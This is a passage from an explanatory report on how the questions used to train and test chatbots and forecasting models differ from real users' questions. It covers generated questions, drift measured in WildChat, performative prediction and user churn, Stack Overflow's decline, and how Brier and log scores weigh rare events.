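The copy trained on harder questions did better even on the easier test, which matched the other copy's training questions. But the same model generated the questions and graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

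A second experiment, with legal documents, avoids some of this problem. Ordinary prompting produced questions that were too hard, and the small model often scored zero on every attempt, so training had nothing to reinforce. The loop made the questions easier, and its training set again gave the better model. On PRBench-Legal, an existing test of legal reasoning, the copy trained on the loop's questions scored 0.441 and the other scored 0.377, with GPT-5 as the grader. Kulikov and colleagues conclude that questions should be neither too hard nor too easy for the model that will learn from them. The loop also cut the average length of the questions from 1,569 characters to 900, which they say brought them closer to the short prompts in PRBench-Legal. Some of the gain may therefore have come from training questions that better matched the test.

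Generated coding problems show a similar benefit from breadth. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained models by rewarding correct solutions. Adding 20,000 generated problems to 25,000 real ones from coding contests improved results on new coding problems. Training on this mix also beat training on 81,000 real problems on most coding measures, with the same total amount of training. Problems generated from random pieces of open-source code worked at least as well as those generated from solutions to real contest problems.

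Breadth also helped when the total number of problems stayed the same. Sancaktar and colleagues compared training on 20,000 generated problems of one type, writing a program from examples, with training on 5,000 of each of four types. The other three types were predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a program fail a test. The model trained on the mixture did better in mathematics, which neither set contained. On coding, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but more likely to solve it within ten.

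A model trained only on one type of generated problem matched the overall coding score of one trained on real problems, but its gains came from easy problems and it got worse at medium ones. The filter had accepted any problem that a test model solved between 1% and 97% of the time, and most of the accepted problems were easy. Common kinds of question can therefore crowd out the rest in generated data, just as popular questions do in logs.

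None of these experiments measured rare questions with high stakes, but they suggest how generated questions could help with them. In the university study, at least 112 of the 165 pages behind the generated questions had no student question at all. If one of those pages explained how to report harassment, for example, a training set made from the students' questions would contain no questions about it, while the generated set would probably include some. Sampling documents evenly acts as a minimum level of coverage for each one, but it doesn't account for stakes, so the harassment page would get about as many questions as an equally long page about the cafeteria. A developer who knows which pages matter most can generate more questions from them.

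### Making generated questions more realistic

A common remedy is to show the generator real questions. The prompts in *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training* (2025) pair sample documents with real queries for the same task, and the model writes a query in the same style for a new document. The examples have to be separate from the test questions. For three of the study's datasets, the researchers had no development data, so they took the examples from the test questions. They kept the example documents out of the generated training set, but the style of the test questions still influenced the training queries.

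Examples seem to help on familiar questions. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, an existing method that puts three examples in the prompt scored 56.3 on real web searches, about three points more than their own method without examples. But when asked for three queries about a management technique, the method with examples wrote the same question three times with slightly different endings. Hussain and Nielbo's prompt also contained real queries, but the generated questions still averaged 21.5 words, probably because the prompt also asked for self-contained questions with specified structures, such as comparisons. Developers should therefore compare the generated questions with the examples to check that the model imitated them.

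Another remedy is to set targets for the mixture. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) presents a tool that turns a description of the expected questions and users into prompts for generating questions. The organizers of a public competition used it to write test questions in seven sets of categories, which covered features such as answer type and phrasing. They also gave each question one of four imagined authors (a novice, an expert, a researcher or a journalist), according to *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025). The tool's creators found that its questions were much more varied than those from other generators, but variety doesn't make them match λ, which the developer still has to estimate and write into the description.

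A developer could use importance weighting to match the Warsaw students' questions on class schedules and internships, but would have to generate questions about the academic calendar, because the generated set has none. Correcting the topics would still leave much of the gap, since the search also did worse within most topics. Setting a target length would help with wording, but the Danish keyword rewrites show that short queries can still be for the wrong information.

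Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions from intended users to find such differences before launch. This takes little effort, and it would have shown that students write short questions and mostly ask about schedules. But a topic that makes up 1% of questions has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, so the developer still has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the rare and important topics.

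Generated sets also need questions that the documents can't answer. A retriever returns something even when no page is suitable, and a language model trained only on answerable questions is unlikely to decline. Kucia and Gawlik cite Unimib Assistant, another university chatbot, which produced links that didn't work and left out crucial information when it had to answer beyond its knowledge. A developer can make unanswerable questions by generating a question from a page and then removing that page from the collection. This imitates missing documents, but it doesn't produce questions that need live or personal information, such as which room a class is in today or whether an application went through. The developer has to generate those separately or collect them from users.

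The training data also needs a suitable response to each of these questions. "Timetable?" calls for a follow-up question about which program the student is in, while a question about live information calls for a link to the system that has it. Hussain and Nielbo gave the lowest possible score to every query for which search found nothing, even if the encyclopedia had no article on the subject. A developer who used that rule to train a model would reward it for answering from irrelevant documents instead of admitting that it had found nothing.

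A bad guess does the most harm when a student's money or place at the university depends on the answer. Kucia and Gawlik point to Pounce, a chatbot for new college students, as evidence that students need a clear way to reach a member of staff when the chatbot can't answer such questions. A generator that works only from documents won't produce examples of that handover unless the developer asks for them.

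## How questions change after release

A predictor trained on questions collected before launch may be used for a year or more, and the questions people ask it can change in that time. This change, called question drift, can move λ away from π even if the two matched at launch. Outside events, such as an election or a new tax form, cause some of the drift. The predictor also causes some, because people who get a bad answer may not ask again.

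### The LENS experiments

To measure drift and its cost, Seegmiller and Preum ran a set of experiments called LENS, for LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift. They took 479,000 English prompts from WildChat, each with the chatbot's first answer, and split them in three ways:

- For time, they put the prompts in date order and cut them into twelve equal groups, which they call months, covering April 2023 to May 2024. They trained models on the months up to some date and tested them on a later month.
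- For user groups, they treated each IP address as one person and sorted people by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. Eight groups had enough data.
- For places, they used the location of the IP address and chose nine cities and regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

Pairing each training source with a different test source gave 192 settings, of which 64 were for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places.

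Each setting compared two models trained from the same starting point. The mismatched model was trained on 10,000 prompts from the training source (5,000 for places). The matched model, which the paper calls the oracle, was trained on the same number from the test source, excluding the test prompts. For each of 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged which model's answer was better, with ties allowed. Seegmiller and Preum did this with three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, so their 27 training sets produced 81 mismatched models. The paper's total of 4.68 million training prompts counts each set once for every setting and model that used it. The 27 sets contain at most 225,000 different examples.

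They measured the similarity of two collections of prompts with MAUVE, a score that other researchers had designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. A language model turns 1,000 prompts from each collection into embeddings, and an algorithm groups similar embeddings into clusters. The share of each collection in each cluster roughly estimates π for the training prompts and λ for the test prompts. MAUVE then compares both estimates with blends of the two, $t\pi+(1-t)\lambda$, for values of t between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the two collections fill the clusters in the same proportions, because every blend is then identical to both estimates. It is close to 0 if the collections hardly share a cluster, because every blend is then far from at least one estimate.

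| Split | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Random samples of WildChat | 0.96 | – | – | – |

The loss rate and the distance between the collections both grew with the time between training and testing. In one setting, a model trained on months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its contests in month 7 to a model trained on months 0 to 7.

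### What the 73% average hides

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as an average loss of 73%, which means that the mismatched models lost 73% of their contests on average, not that their answers became 73% worse. Two equally good models would each lose about 41% of their contests if ties were as common as in the time split, so the older models' 44% is close to an even match. Ignoring ties, the older models trailed by about 31 points under the formula that ranks models in Chatbot Arena.

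The effect of drift looks mild partly because the two models' training data overlapped. When the test came from month 5, for example, the mismatched model might have trained on months 0 to 2 and the matched model on months 0 to 5. About half of the matched model's examples then also came from months 0 to 2, and only a sixth came from month 5. The time split therefore estimates how much a developer gains by adding recent logs to an old training set, and that gain seems modest over about a year. Training the matched model on month 5 alone would better estimate the full effect of drift.

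The results for user groups are harder to believe. A loss rate of 87% against a win rate of 2% corresponds to a gap of about 670 Arena points. That is more than three times what Cohere's 7-billion-parameter model would have gained from Arena data if human voters had agreed with GPT-4o. Yet the two models in this comparison differed only in which visitors to the same website had supplied their 10,000 prompts. User groups also differed less from each other than months did, both by MAUVE and by the study's other three measures of similarity.

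If unfamiliar questions caused the losses, the mismatched models should have lost more often where the questions were less familiar. In the user-group split, MAUVE similarity scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2, but loss rates varied by only two to four points. With 100 prompts per setting, chance alone would produce about that much variation. Seegmiller and Preum report that similarity and loss are often related in this split, but the relation can't be strong. In the split by place, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo lost 77% of its contests on prompts from California, below the 88% average for pairs of places. But the MAUVE score for Tokyo and California was 0.54, the same as the average in the split by time, where models lost only 44% of their contests.

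Repeated prompts may explain part of the gap. Seegmiller and Preum found that heavy users often sent one template with different text filled in. Removing exact duplicates doesn't remove these prompts, so the matched model could have trained on templates that also appeared in its test set. OpenAI avoided this with InstructGPT by never dividing a customer's prompts between the training and test sets. Templates are a weaker explanation for the groups of light users, whose prompts were more varied but whose loss rates were also high.

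Differences in the quality of the training answers can't be the main cause, because every pair of groups was compared twice, once on each group's prompts, and the matched model nearly always won. Judge bias could be a cause, since GPT-4o made all the decisions and may favor the format or length common to a group's training answers. It has no general preference for the matched model, though, because its decisions on the time split were almost even.

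Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity of 72 pairs of random samples from WildChat, but they didn't run the simple control of training models on those samples and comparing the models head to head. Two such models should win about equally often. If they didn't, something other than question drift would be affecting the results. Having people or a second model judge a few hundred of the comparisons would also help. Without these checks, the time result is a believable estimate of a small effect, while the size of the other two is uncertain. The models are also small by current standards, although the 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the 7-billion-parameter one.

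### New users and new habits

Logs from chatbots show how much λ can move within months. Hicke and Tomlinson sorted conversations by what the user wanted, and compared the beginning and end of their records for Bing Copilot (April to September 2024) and WildChat (March 2023 to August 2024):

| Kind of request | Copilot, start | Copilot, end | WildChat, start | WildChat, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
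| Looking up a fact | 62.4% | 49.2% | 32.2% | 16.6% |
| Researching a subject | 12.7% | 19.2% | 22.7% | 11.3% |
| Generating text | 6.1% | 11.6% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

Requests for research rose on one service and fell on the other, so a developer can't assume that the questions it receives will change in the same way as another service's.

Most of the change on Copilot came from new users with different habits. The habits of individual users changed only about a third as much as those of the whole population, and the most active users already behaved differently in their first conversations. A developer who surveys long-standing customers about their changing needs would therefore miss most of the change.

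*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that individual participants used ChatGPT for an increasingly diverse range of topics, with a marked rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o. They also turned to it more often for sensitive subjects such as health and mental health. Copilot's users, by contrast, narrowed their range of tasks over a similar period. The two groups used different products, and people who come to trust a chatbot may use it for more parts of their lives, while people who find one good use for it may stick to that. If trust does broaden use in this way, high-stakes questions become more common after release, and logs from the first months will underrepresent them.

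### Predictors that change their own questions

The arrival of GPT-4o may have changed what people asked ChatGPT. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such effects, in which a prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

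Their main tool is a distribution map, which assigns to every possible model the distribution of data that will follow if someone deploys it. For a question-answering predictor Q, the map gives λ(Q), the mixture of questions that people ask once Q is in use. The average loss that users experience is then

$$\sum_k \lambda_k(Q)\,\ell_k(Q).$$

Perdomo and colleagues use the term performative risk for a predictor's expected loss on the data that results from its own release. Because the predictor affects both the answers and the questions people ask, this risk can fall when the predictor answers better or when people with difficult questions stop asking them.

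Developers usually respond to drift by retraining on recent data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a loop in which developers optimize the model and deployment then shifts the distribution. If the loop settles down, it ends at a performatively stable predictor $Q^*$, which is the best one for the questions that it itself brings about:

$$Q^*=\arg\min_Q \sum_k \lambda_k(Q^*)\,\ell_k(Q).$$

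Retraining $Q^*$ on its own logs would change nothing. But $Q^*$ need not have the lowest performative risk, and a predictor with the lowest risk need not be accurate. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias grows with the forecast. For example, if the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5, the stable forecast is 0.75, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.83, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Its expected error is lower because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. A question-answering predictor can also improve its average performance in an undesirable way, by driving off people whose questions are hard.

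Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Large neural networks don't meet the condition on the loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition on the data and proves convergence for any algorithm that updates continually and whose average regret against the best fixed model shrinks to zero. These theorems are about stability, and a predictor can be stable even after all the users with hard questions have stopped using it.

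The theory also assumes that a model always produces the same distribution, no matter when someone deploys it. This isn't true of questions in the short run. People who gave up on a chatbot last year may not return when it improves, and others may leave gradually even if it stays the same.

### A topic that shrinks while the need stays the same

Suppose people ask a chatbot 1,000 questions in its first month, 80% about topic A and 20% about topic B. The chatbot answers 90% of A questions and 60% of B questions correctly, and people return in proportion to accuracy. Of the 800 questions about A, 720 come back the next month, and of the 200 about B, 120 come back:

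| Month | Questions about A | Questions about B | B's share | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 84.0% |
| Second | 720 | 120 | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Third | 648 | 72 | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| Fourth | 583 | 43 | 6.9% | 87.9% |

The same people still need answers about B as often as before, but they now look elsewhere or do without. Average accuracy has risen by almost four points, although the chatbot hasn't improved. A developer who watched only that average and the topic shares would conclude that the product was getting better and that interest in B was fading. The fall in total questions from 1,000 to 626 is a better warning.

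Now suppose the developer retrains the chatbot every month on a fixed number of logged questions, with topics in the proportions given by λ, and that the error rate on a topic is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of examples. B's share of questions falls from 20% to 14%, 9% and 4%. As its share of training shrinks, accuracy on B falls from 60% to 53% and then to 40%, yet average accuracy still rises for the first two rounds. Novikov's model, in which rare kinds of question are dropped from training, leaves this danger open. If B is about drug overdoses, the developer has made the predictor worse at the questions that matter most by matching its training data to the logged questions.

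New users slow the decline. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, include them in a model of the number of users $N_k$ in each group:

$$N_k^{(t+1)}=N_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\ell_k)+b_k.$$

Here $\nu(\ell_k)$ is the fraction of users who return when their loss is $\ell_k$, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The example uses this rule with ν equal to accuracy and no newcomers. If instead 80 people with A questions and 20 with B questions arrive every month, the number of A questions stays at 800, while the number of B questions falls toward 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50. B questions then settle at about 6% of use, although 20% of newcomers have them.

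A developer can look for topics that users have stopped asking about by comparing new users' first questions with all questions. If topic B makes up 20% of first questions but 6% of all questions, the developer has reason to examine the answers about B. First questions will still underestimate the need for answers about B if people have heard that the chatbot is bad at it.

The evidence that people behave this way is indirect. In Hicke and Tomlinson's analysis, more active Copilot users completed their tasks more often, as one would expect if people stay when a chatbot works for them. On WildChat, the chatbots completed 94% of the least active users' requests for generated text, the highest rate of any kind of request, and the share of these requests more than doubled. They completed only 62% of requests to find a website, the lowest rate, and people almost never made them. But a model judged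 whether each task was complete, and two human annotators agreed on only 62% of a sample. People may also have avoided asking for websites because search engines already find them well.

### Training for the group with the worst answers

Hashimoto and colleagues studied how repeated retraining affects groups of users, such as people with minority accents who use a speech recognizer. They showed that it can harm a group even when the group starts out equal. In their simulation, two groups of 1,000 users began with similarly high accuracy. Chance made one group slightly smaller, the retrained model favored the larger one, and after 500 rounds the smaller group had almost disappeared from the data. This happens when improving the model for one group makes it enough worse for another and users are quick to leave.

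Their remedy changes what training tries to minimize. Instead of the average loss over all questions, a developer can minimize the loss of the group that does worst:

$$\min_Q\;\max_k\;\ell_k(Q).$$

Worst-group training requires knowing which group each example belongs to, but services often don't know their users' accents or backgrounds. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest average loss over all mixtures of examples within a certain distance of the observed mixture. Training ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold η and squares the excess for the rest. With η = 0.5, examples with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.16 and 1.

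In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for both groups, while ordinary retraining usually failed the smaller group after about 300 rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues also tested it on autocomplete software trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They paid people online to retype tweets with the software and asked whether they would keep using it. For African-American English, the minority in the comparison, the share who said yes rose from 0.70 to 0.85, and satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. Both fell slightly for Standard American English. Over three rounds without newcomers, a return rate of 0.70 keeps 34% of users and a rate of 0.85 keeps 61%. But the participants were retyping other people's tweets and only stated an intention, and the researchers simulated the long-run effects from their answers.

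The version without group labels has a serious weakness for rare, high-stakes questions because it emphasizes whatever the predictor gets wrong. In the earlier example of a million questions, most of the mistakes are on common questions, so about 95% of the extra attention would go to those, including ambiguous ones that nobody could answer. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee becomes loose when the group to protect is small, and that people could abuse the method by submitting difficult junk. They add that no algorithm can protect a group that has nearly vanished from the data.

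If a developer can name the dangerous topics, it is better to treat each as its own group and multiply its loss by a weight that reflects the stakes. A minimum number of examples per topic then keeps the topic in the training set after users stop asking about it. Neither measure helps if people leave for reasons other than poor accuracy. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that equalizing a quantity between groups can still let one of them shrink if that quantity doesn't match what drives people away. If people stop asking about overdoses because the chatbot refuses to discuss them, better accuracy on the questions it does answer won't bring them back.

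### Questions leaving public forums

A predictor can also change the questions that people ask elsewhere, including the ones its successors will train on. Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers ask and answer questions, supplied much of the early training data for language models about code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives its monthly totals of new questions:

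| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions on Stack Overflow, not counting deleted ones, had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT's release, a decline that many programmers blame on the site's harsh treatment of beginners. The much steeper fall since then coincided with the spread of AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using such tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in the site's surveys. Programmers presumably still need help with their code, but many now ask in private chats, where only the chatbot's owner sees the question.

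The remaining questions are harder. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had a model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from an average of 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The loss of basic questions was concentrated in topics with plenty of existing material, where a language model is likely to do well.

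These are shares of a shrinking total. A rough calculation that applies them to the whole site suggests that advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200, and basic ones from about 37,000 to about 280. A developer who trained on the site's recent questions would see what looks like strong demand for advanced help, but the share of advanced questions rose only because other questions fell faster.

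A chatbot's logs therefore lose the questions it answers badly, while forums lose the ones that chatbots answer well. The questions people still ask on a forum may show a developer where its predictor is weak. But Stack Overflow now gets under 1,000 questions a month across all of programming, which is too few to learn much about any rare topic.

Other communities have held up better. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice with 90 hobby communities, where a chatbot is a poorer substitute. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, and the results rule out a relative fall of more than 3.4%. The main comparison covers only the first six months. The paper also examines 2024 and 2025, but Google's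 new AI answers and its licensing deal with Reddit could have affected the numbers in those years too.

Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies. For example, posts in communities for idle curiosity fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling at about that rate. Anyone who attributes question drift to a new predictor should make the same check, because the questions may already have been changing.

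The advice communities include r/AskDocs and r/legaladvice, where people describe symptoms and legal disputes to strangers. A developer whose logs contain few medical or legal questions can read these communities to see how people word them, although people may tell a doctor on Reddit things they wouldn't tell a chatbot, and vice versa.

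## Forecasting models trained on generated questions

A forecasting model returns probabilities for future events, so its developer can train on a question only once the outcome is known, whereas a chatbot's developer needs only someone who can write a good answer. The need for known outcomes limits π before the developer chooses any topics.

Developers rarely wait for new events to happen before training a forecasting model. A language model has almost no information about events after its training text ends, so a developer can take a model whose training text stops in 2024 and give it questions about 2025, along with news from before each forecast date. The model reasons and states a probability, a formula scores the probability against the outcome, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to better scores.

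### Where the questions come from

People bet money on events at Polymarket and submit probabilities at Metaculus, and both sites publish precise rules for deciding each outcome. But people write the sites' questions by hand, which keeps training sets small. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events in *AlphaBet*, and Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained one on questions from just over 2,100 events in *Do Your Own Research*.

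Templates give a larger supply of questions. Software inserts a published statistic into a standard question about whether it will be higher on some later date. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated test of 1,000 questions whose answers nobody knows yet, mixes template questions with questions from markets. One example in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) is whether the temperature at a French airport would be higher on December 15, 2024 than a week earlier. The answers always arrive on time, but templates work only for things that someone already measures regularly.

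The largest training sets come from news. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a language model read 248,321 articles from five outlets and wrote up to three questions about each, with short answers taken from the article. A sample question, which the researchers produced in the same way from a later article, asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A second model and some simple rules then removed 93% of the questions from the original articles:

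| Requirement | Questions left |
|---|---|
| None | 744,963 |
| The article clearly settles the answer | 295,274 |
| Only the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| The wording doesn't give away the answer | 150,500 |
| The answer isn't a number | 62,279 |
| The outcome came after the start of 2024 | 52,183 |

More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer before the second model rewrote them. Training on unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, and 10,000 fully filtered questions worked better than 30,000 that had only been rewritten. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports that uncurated questions lowered performance.

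A developer can also write the question before looking for the answer. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated yes/no questions from news published before a cutoff date. Another model then read later news to find the outcomes, and the researchers discarded any question it couldn't settle with confidence. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to build a test. AI agents searched the web and wrote 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025. Other agents kept only the questions that had the highest ratings for quality and clarity and whose outcomes they were sure they could check. Removing duplicates left 1,499.

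### What the training achieves

Most of these projects report a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The forecasting company Mantic, which describes its method in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, instead reports the Metaculus score. Higher is better on that score, and always answering 50% scores 0.

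| Project | Training questions | Test questions | Score before training | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 from news | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 (Brier) | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines and Mantic | about 10,000 generated | Metaculus tournament, spring 2025 | 38.6 (Metaculus) | 45.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,028 Polymarket events | 230 later events | 0.731 (Brier, several options) | 0.626 |

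The training carries over to questions that people wrote. The model trained by Turtel and colleagues improved its Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 on new generated questions, and it improved more on Metaculus questions. They suggest this may be because Metaculus questions often concern prominent events, which get more news coverage.

The benefit of training carries over less well between question formats. Chandak and colleagues trained copies of a small model on 20,000 questions each. Training on yes/no questions barely improved the model's answers to open questions such as "who" and "where", and training on open questions alone didn't improve its answers to yes/no questions from Metaculus. A half-and-half mixture improved both, so they added 2,000 yes/no questions to their final training set.

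One comparison seems to favor training on the same source as the test, but the two versions of the model also got their evidence differently during training. Ye and colleagues trained the same model separately on Polymarket events and with Chandak's method, which uses news questions. On later Polymarket events, the news version scored 0.765, worse than the untrained model's 0.731 (lower is better). On FutureX, a test with questions from many websites, the news version improved on the untrained model's score, from 0.612 to 0.583, while the Polymarket version reached 0.528. The Polymarket version had learned to search for evidence, while the news version had learned from articles that a program had already chosen, and Ye and colleagues think this explains the difference. Testing the effect of the source would require training both versions in the same way.

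### What each source over-represents

The questions on a prediction market reflect what its users enjoy betting on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a count of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, in which sports made up 468 of the 914 from Polymarket. Metaculus leaned toward science and technology. Manifold, another market, has many questions about its users' own lives, such as whether the person asking will go to the gym that day. Developers can increase this skew when they select questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a test that each day takes the 30 most-traded questions from Polymarket events due to end the next day.

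Templates over-represent topics that have a convenient database. Half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes forecasting tests for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings, which are of little use to most people who need forecasts.

News over-represents events that happened, so a model that writes questions from articles will produce few questions about events that didn't, such as a bridge not collapsing. It may also write questions that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues give the example of whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. They estimate that over 90% of the questions in one news-based dataset were too specific in this way, and weak classifiers could use shortcuts to answer more than 80% of its yes/no questions correctly.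 In Chandak's dataset, 45% of the answers are people's names and 20% are places.

Writing the question first reduces this bias, but the news still determines the topics. In the set by Bosse and colleagues, 22.5% of questions concern regulation and policy, 8.1% diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and 5.6% hurricanes and other extreme weather. The researchers suggest biosecurity and AI development as topics for future questions.

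### What the need for an outcome excludes

Developers want answers soon, so they choose events with close deadlines. All the questions by Bosse and colleagues had to resolve within eleven weeks, and those in *Future-as-Label* covered events from days to several weeks ahead.

Including every older question that already has an answer would introduce a bias, especially for disasters. One question in an existing dataset was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. A dataset from 2024 can include the answer to that question only if it is "yes", because "no" can't be confirmed until 2036. A developer who collects every resolved question will therefore get long-term questions about disasters mostly when the disaster occurred. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early. They recommend using only questions whose every possible outcome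 could be checked by now. That removes the bias, but it also removes questions about the next ten years.

Gradual change is hard to turn into a question with a clear answer. *Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026) trained a model to predict which of the risks that companies list in their official filings would materialize. The model's Brier score was 0.109 for legal and regulatory events and 0.136 for disruptions to operations, but higher (worse) for weak sales and falling margins. According to the paper, this is because companies disclose a lawsuit plainly, while a financial outcome depends on degree and cumulative effects. Chandak's dataset excluded questions with numerical answers, including any about how many people or how much money, which removed more than half of the questions left after earlier filters.

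Some events are also hard to rule out. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of reports is good evidence that it didn't happen. Bosse and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for obscure events. One of their questions was whether the US Treasury would add at least five names connected with Venezuela to a sanctions list. Their automated checkers got the outcome wrong because they found no news reports and didn't search the list itself.

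It would be useful to compare these questions with the ones that governments, insurers and hospitals want answered, but nobody seems to have collected a large set of those. The closest evidence is the list of goals that Bosse and colleagues set for their questions. Their primary goals include timely resolution and outcomes that aren't nearly certain. Relevance to decisions is a secondary goal because it depends on who is deciding. Only 19 of ForecastBench's 6,402 questions come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which supports US policymakers.

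A health minister deciding whether to stockpile vaccines wants to know how likely a pandemic is in the next ten years, how many people it would kill and how much a stockpile would help. These questions are long-term, numerical and conditional, so the usual filters would exclude all of them. Developers could find out how typical such questions are by asking a few dozen officials what they needed to know for recent decisions. Kucia and Gawlik recommended a similar exercise with students before launching a university chatbot.

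### How the scoring rule treats rare events

Even if the training set contains the right questions, the scoring rule affects how much the model learns from each. The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. They differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong one. If the true probability is q and the model answers p, the expected extra penalties are

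$$\text{Brier: }(p-q)^2,\qquad \text{log: }q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

| True probability | Model's answer | Extra Brier penalty | Extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

By the Brier score, answering 60% when the true probability is 50% is about 123 times as bad as answering 0.1% when it is 1%. By the log score, it is only about 1.5 times as bad. The second mistake can easily cost more in practice. If a flood would cause $500 million in damage and a barrier costs $2 million, the barrier is worth building at a flood probability of 1%, when the expected damage is $5 million, but not at 0.1%, when it is $500,000.

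The scoring rule therefore sets how much each mistake counts, even though nobody chose those weights to reflect the stakes. Under the Brier score, about 123 questions with the first mistake add up to the same penalty as one question with the second, so a coverage floor for rare events may achieve little. The same problem affects the choice between finished models. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A model that predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin tosses scores 0.125. A model that knows only the average rate of the rare events but does somewhat better on the coin tosses ranks higher, with a lower score of about 0.1.

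Many developers use the Brier score anyway, because log scores can make training unstable. If a model gives an event a 0.1% chance and it happens, the log penalty is 6.9, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Mantic found that training was more stable with Brier scores.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model on the same 7,076 generated questions, separately with each of five scoring rules. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.110 before training, 0.057 after training with the Brier score and 0.043 after training with the log score. Both trained versions had Brier scores of about 0.165, down from 0.186 before training. These are averages over 965 test questions, of which 28.5% resolved "yes". The calibration measure puts all forecasts below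 10% in one group, so changing a forecast from 0.1% to 1% barely affects it.

They also tried a rule designed to emphasize low probabilities, but its formula puts the most emphasis on probabilities of about 12.5%. The rule still penalizes answering 60% instead of 50% more than 50 times as heavily as answering 0.1% instead of 1%. With every rule, they treated any answer below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the scoring did not reward the model for distinguishing a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

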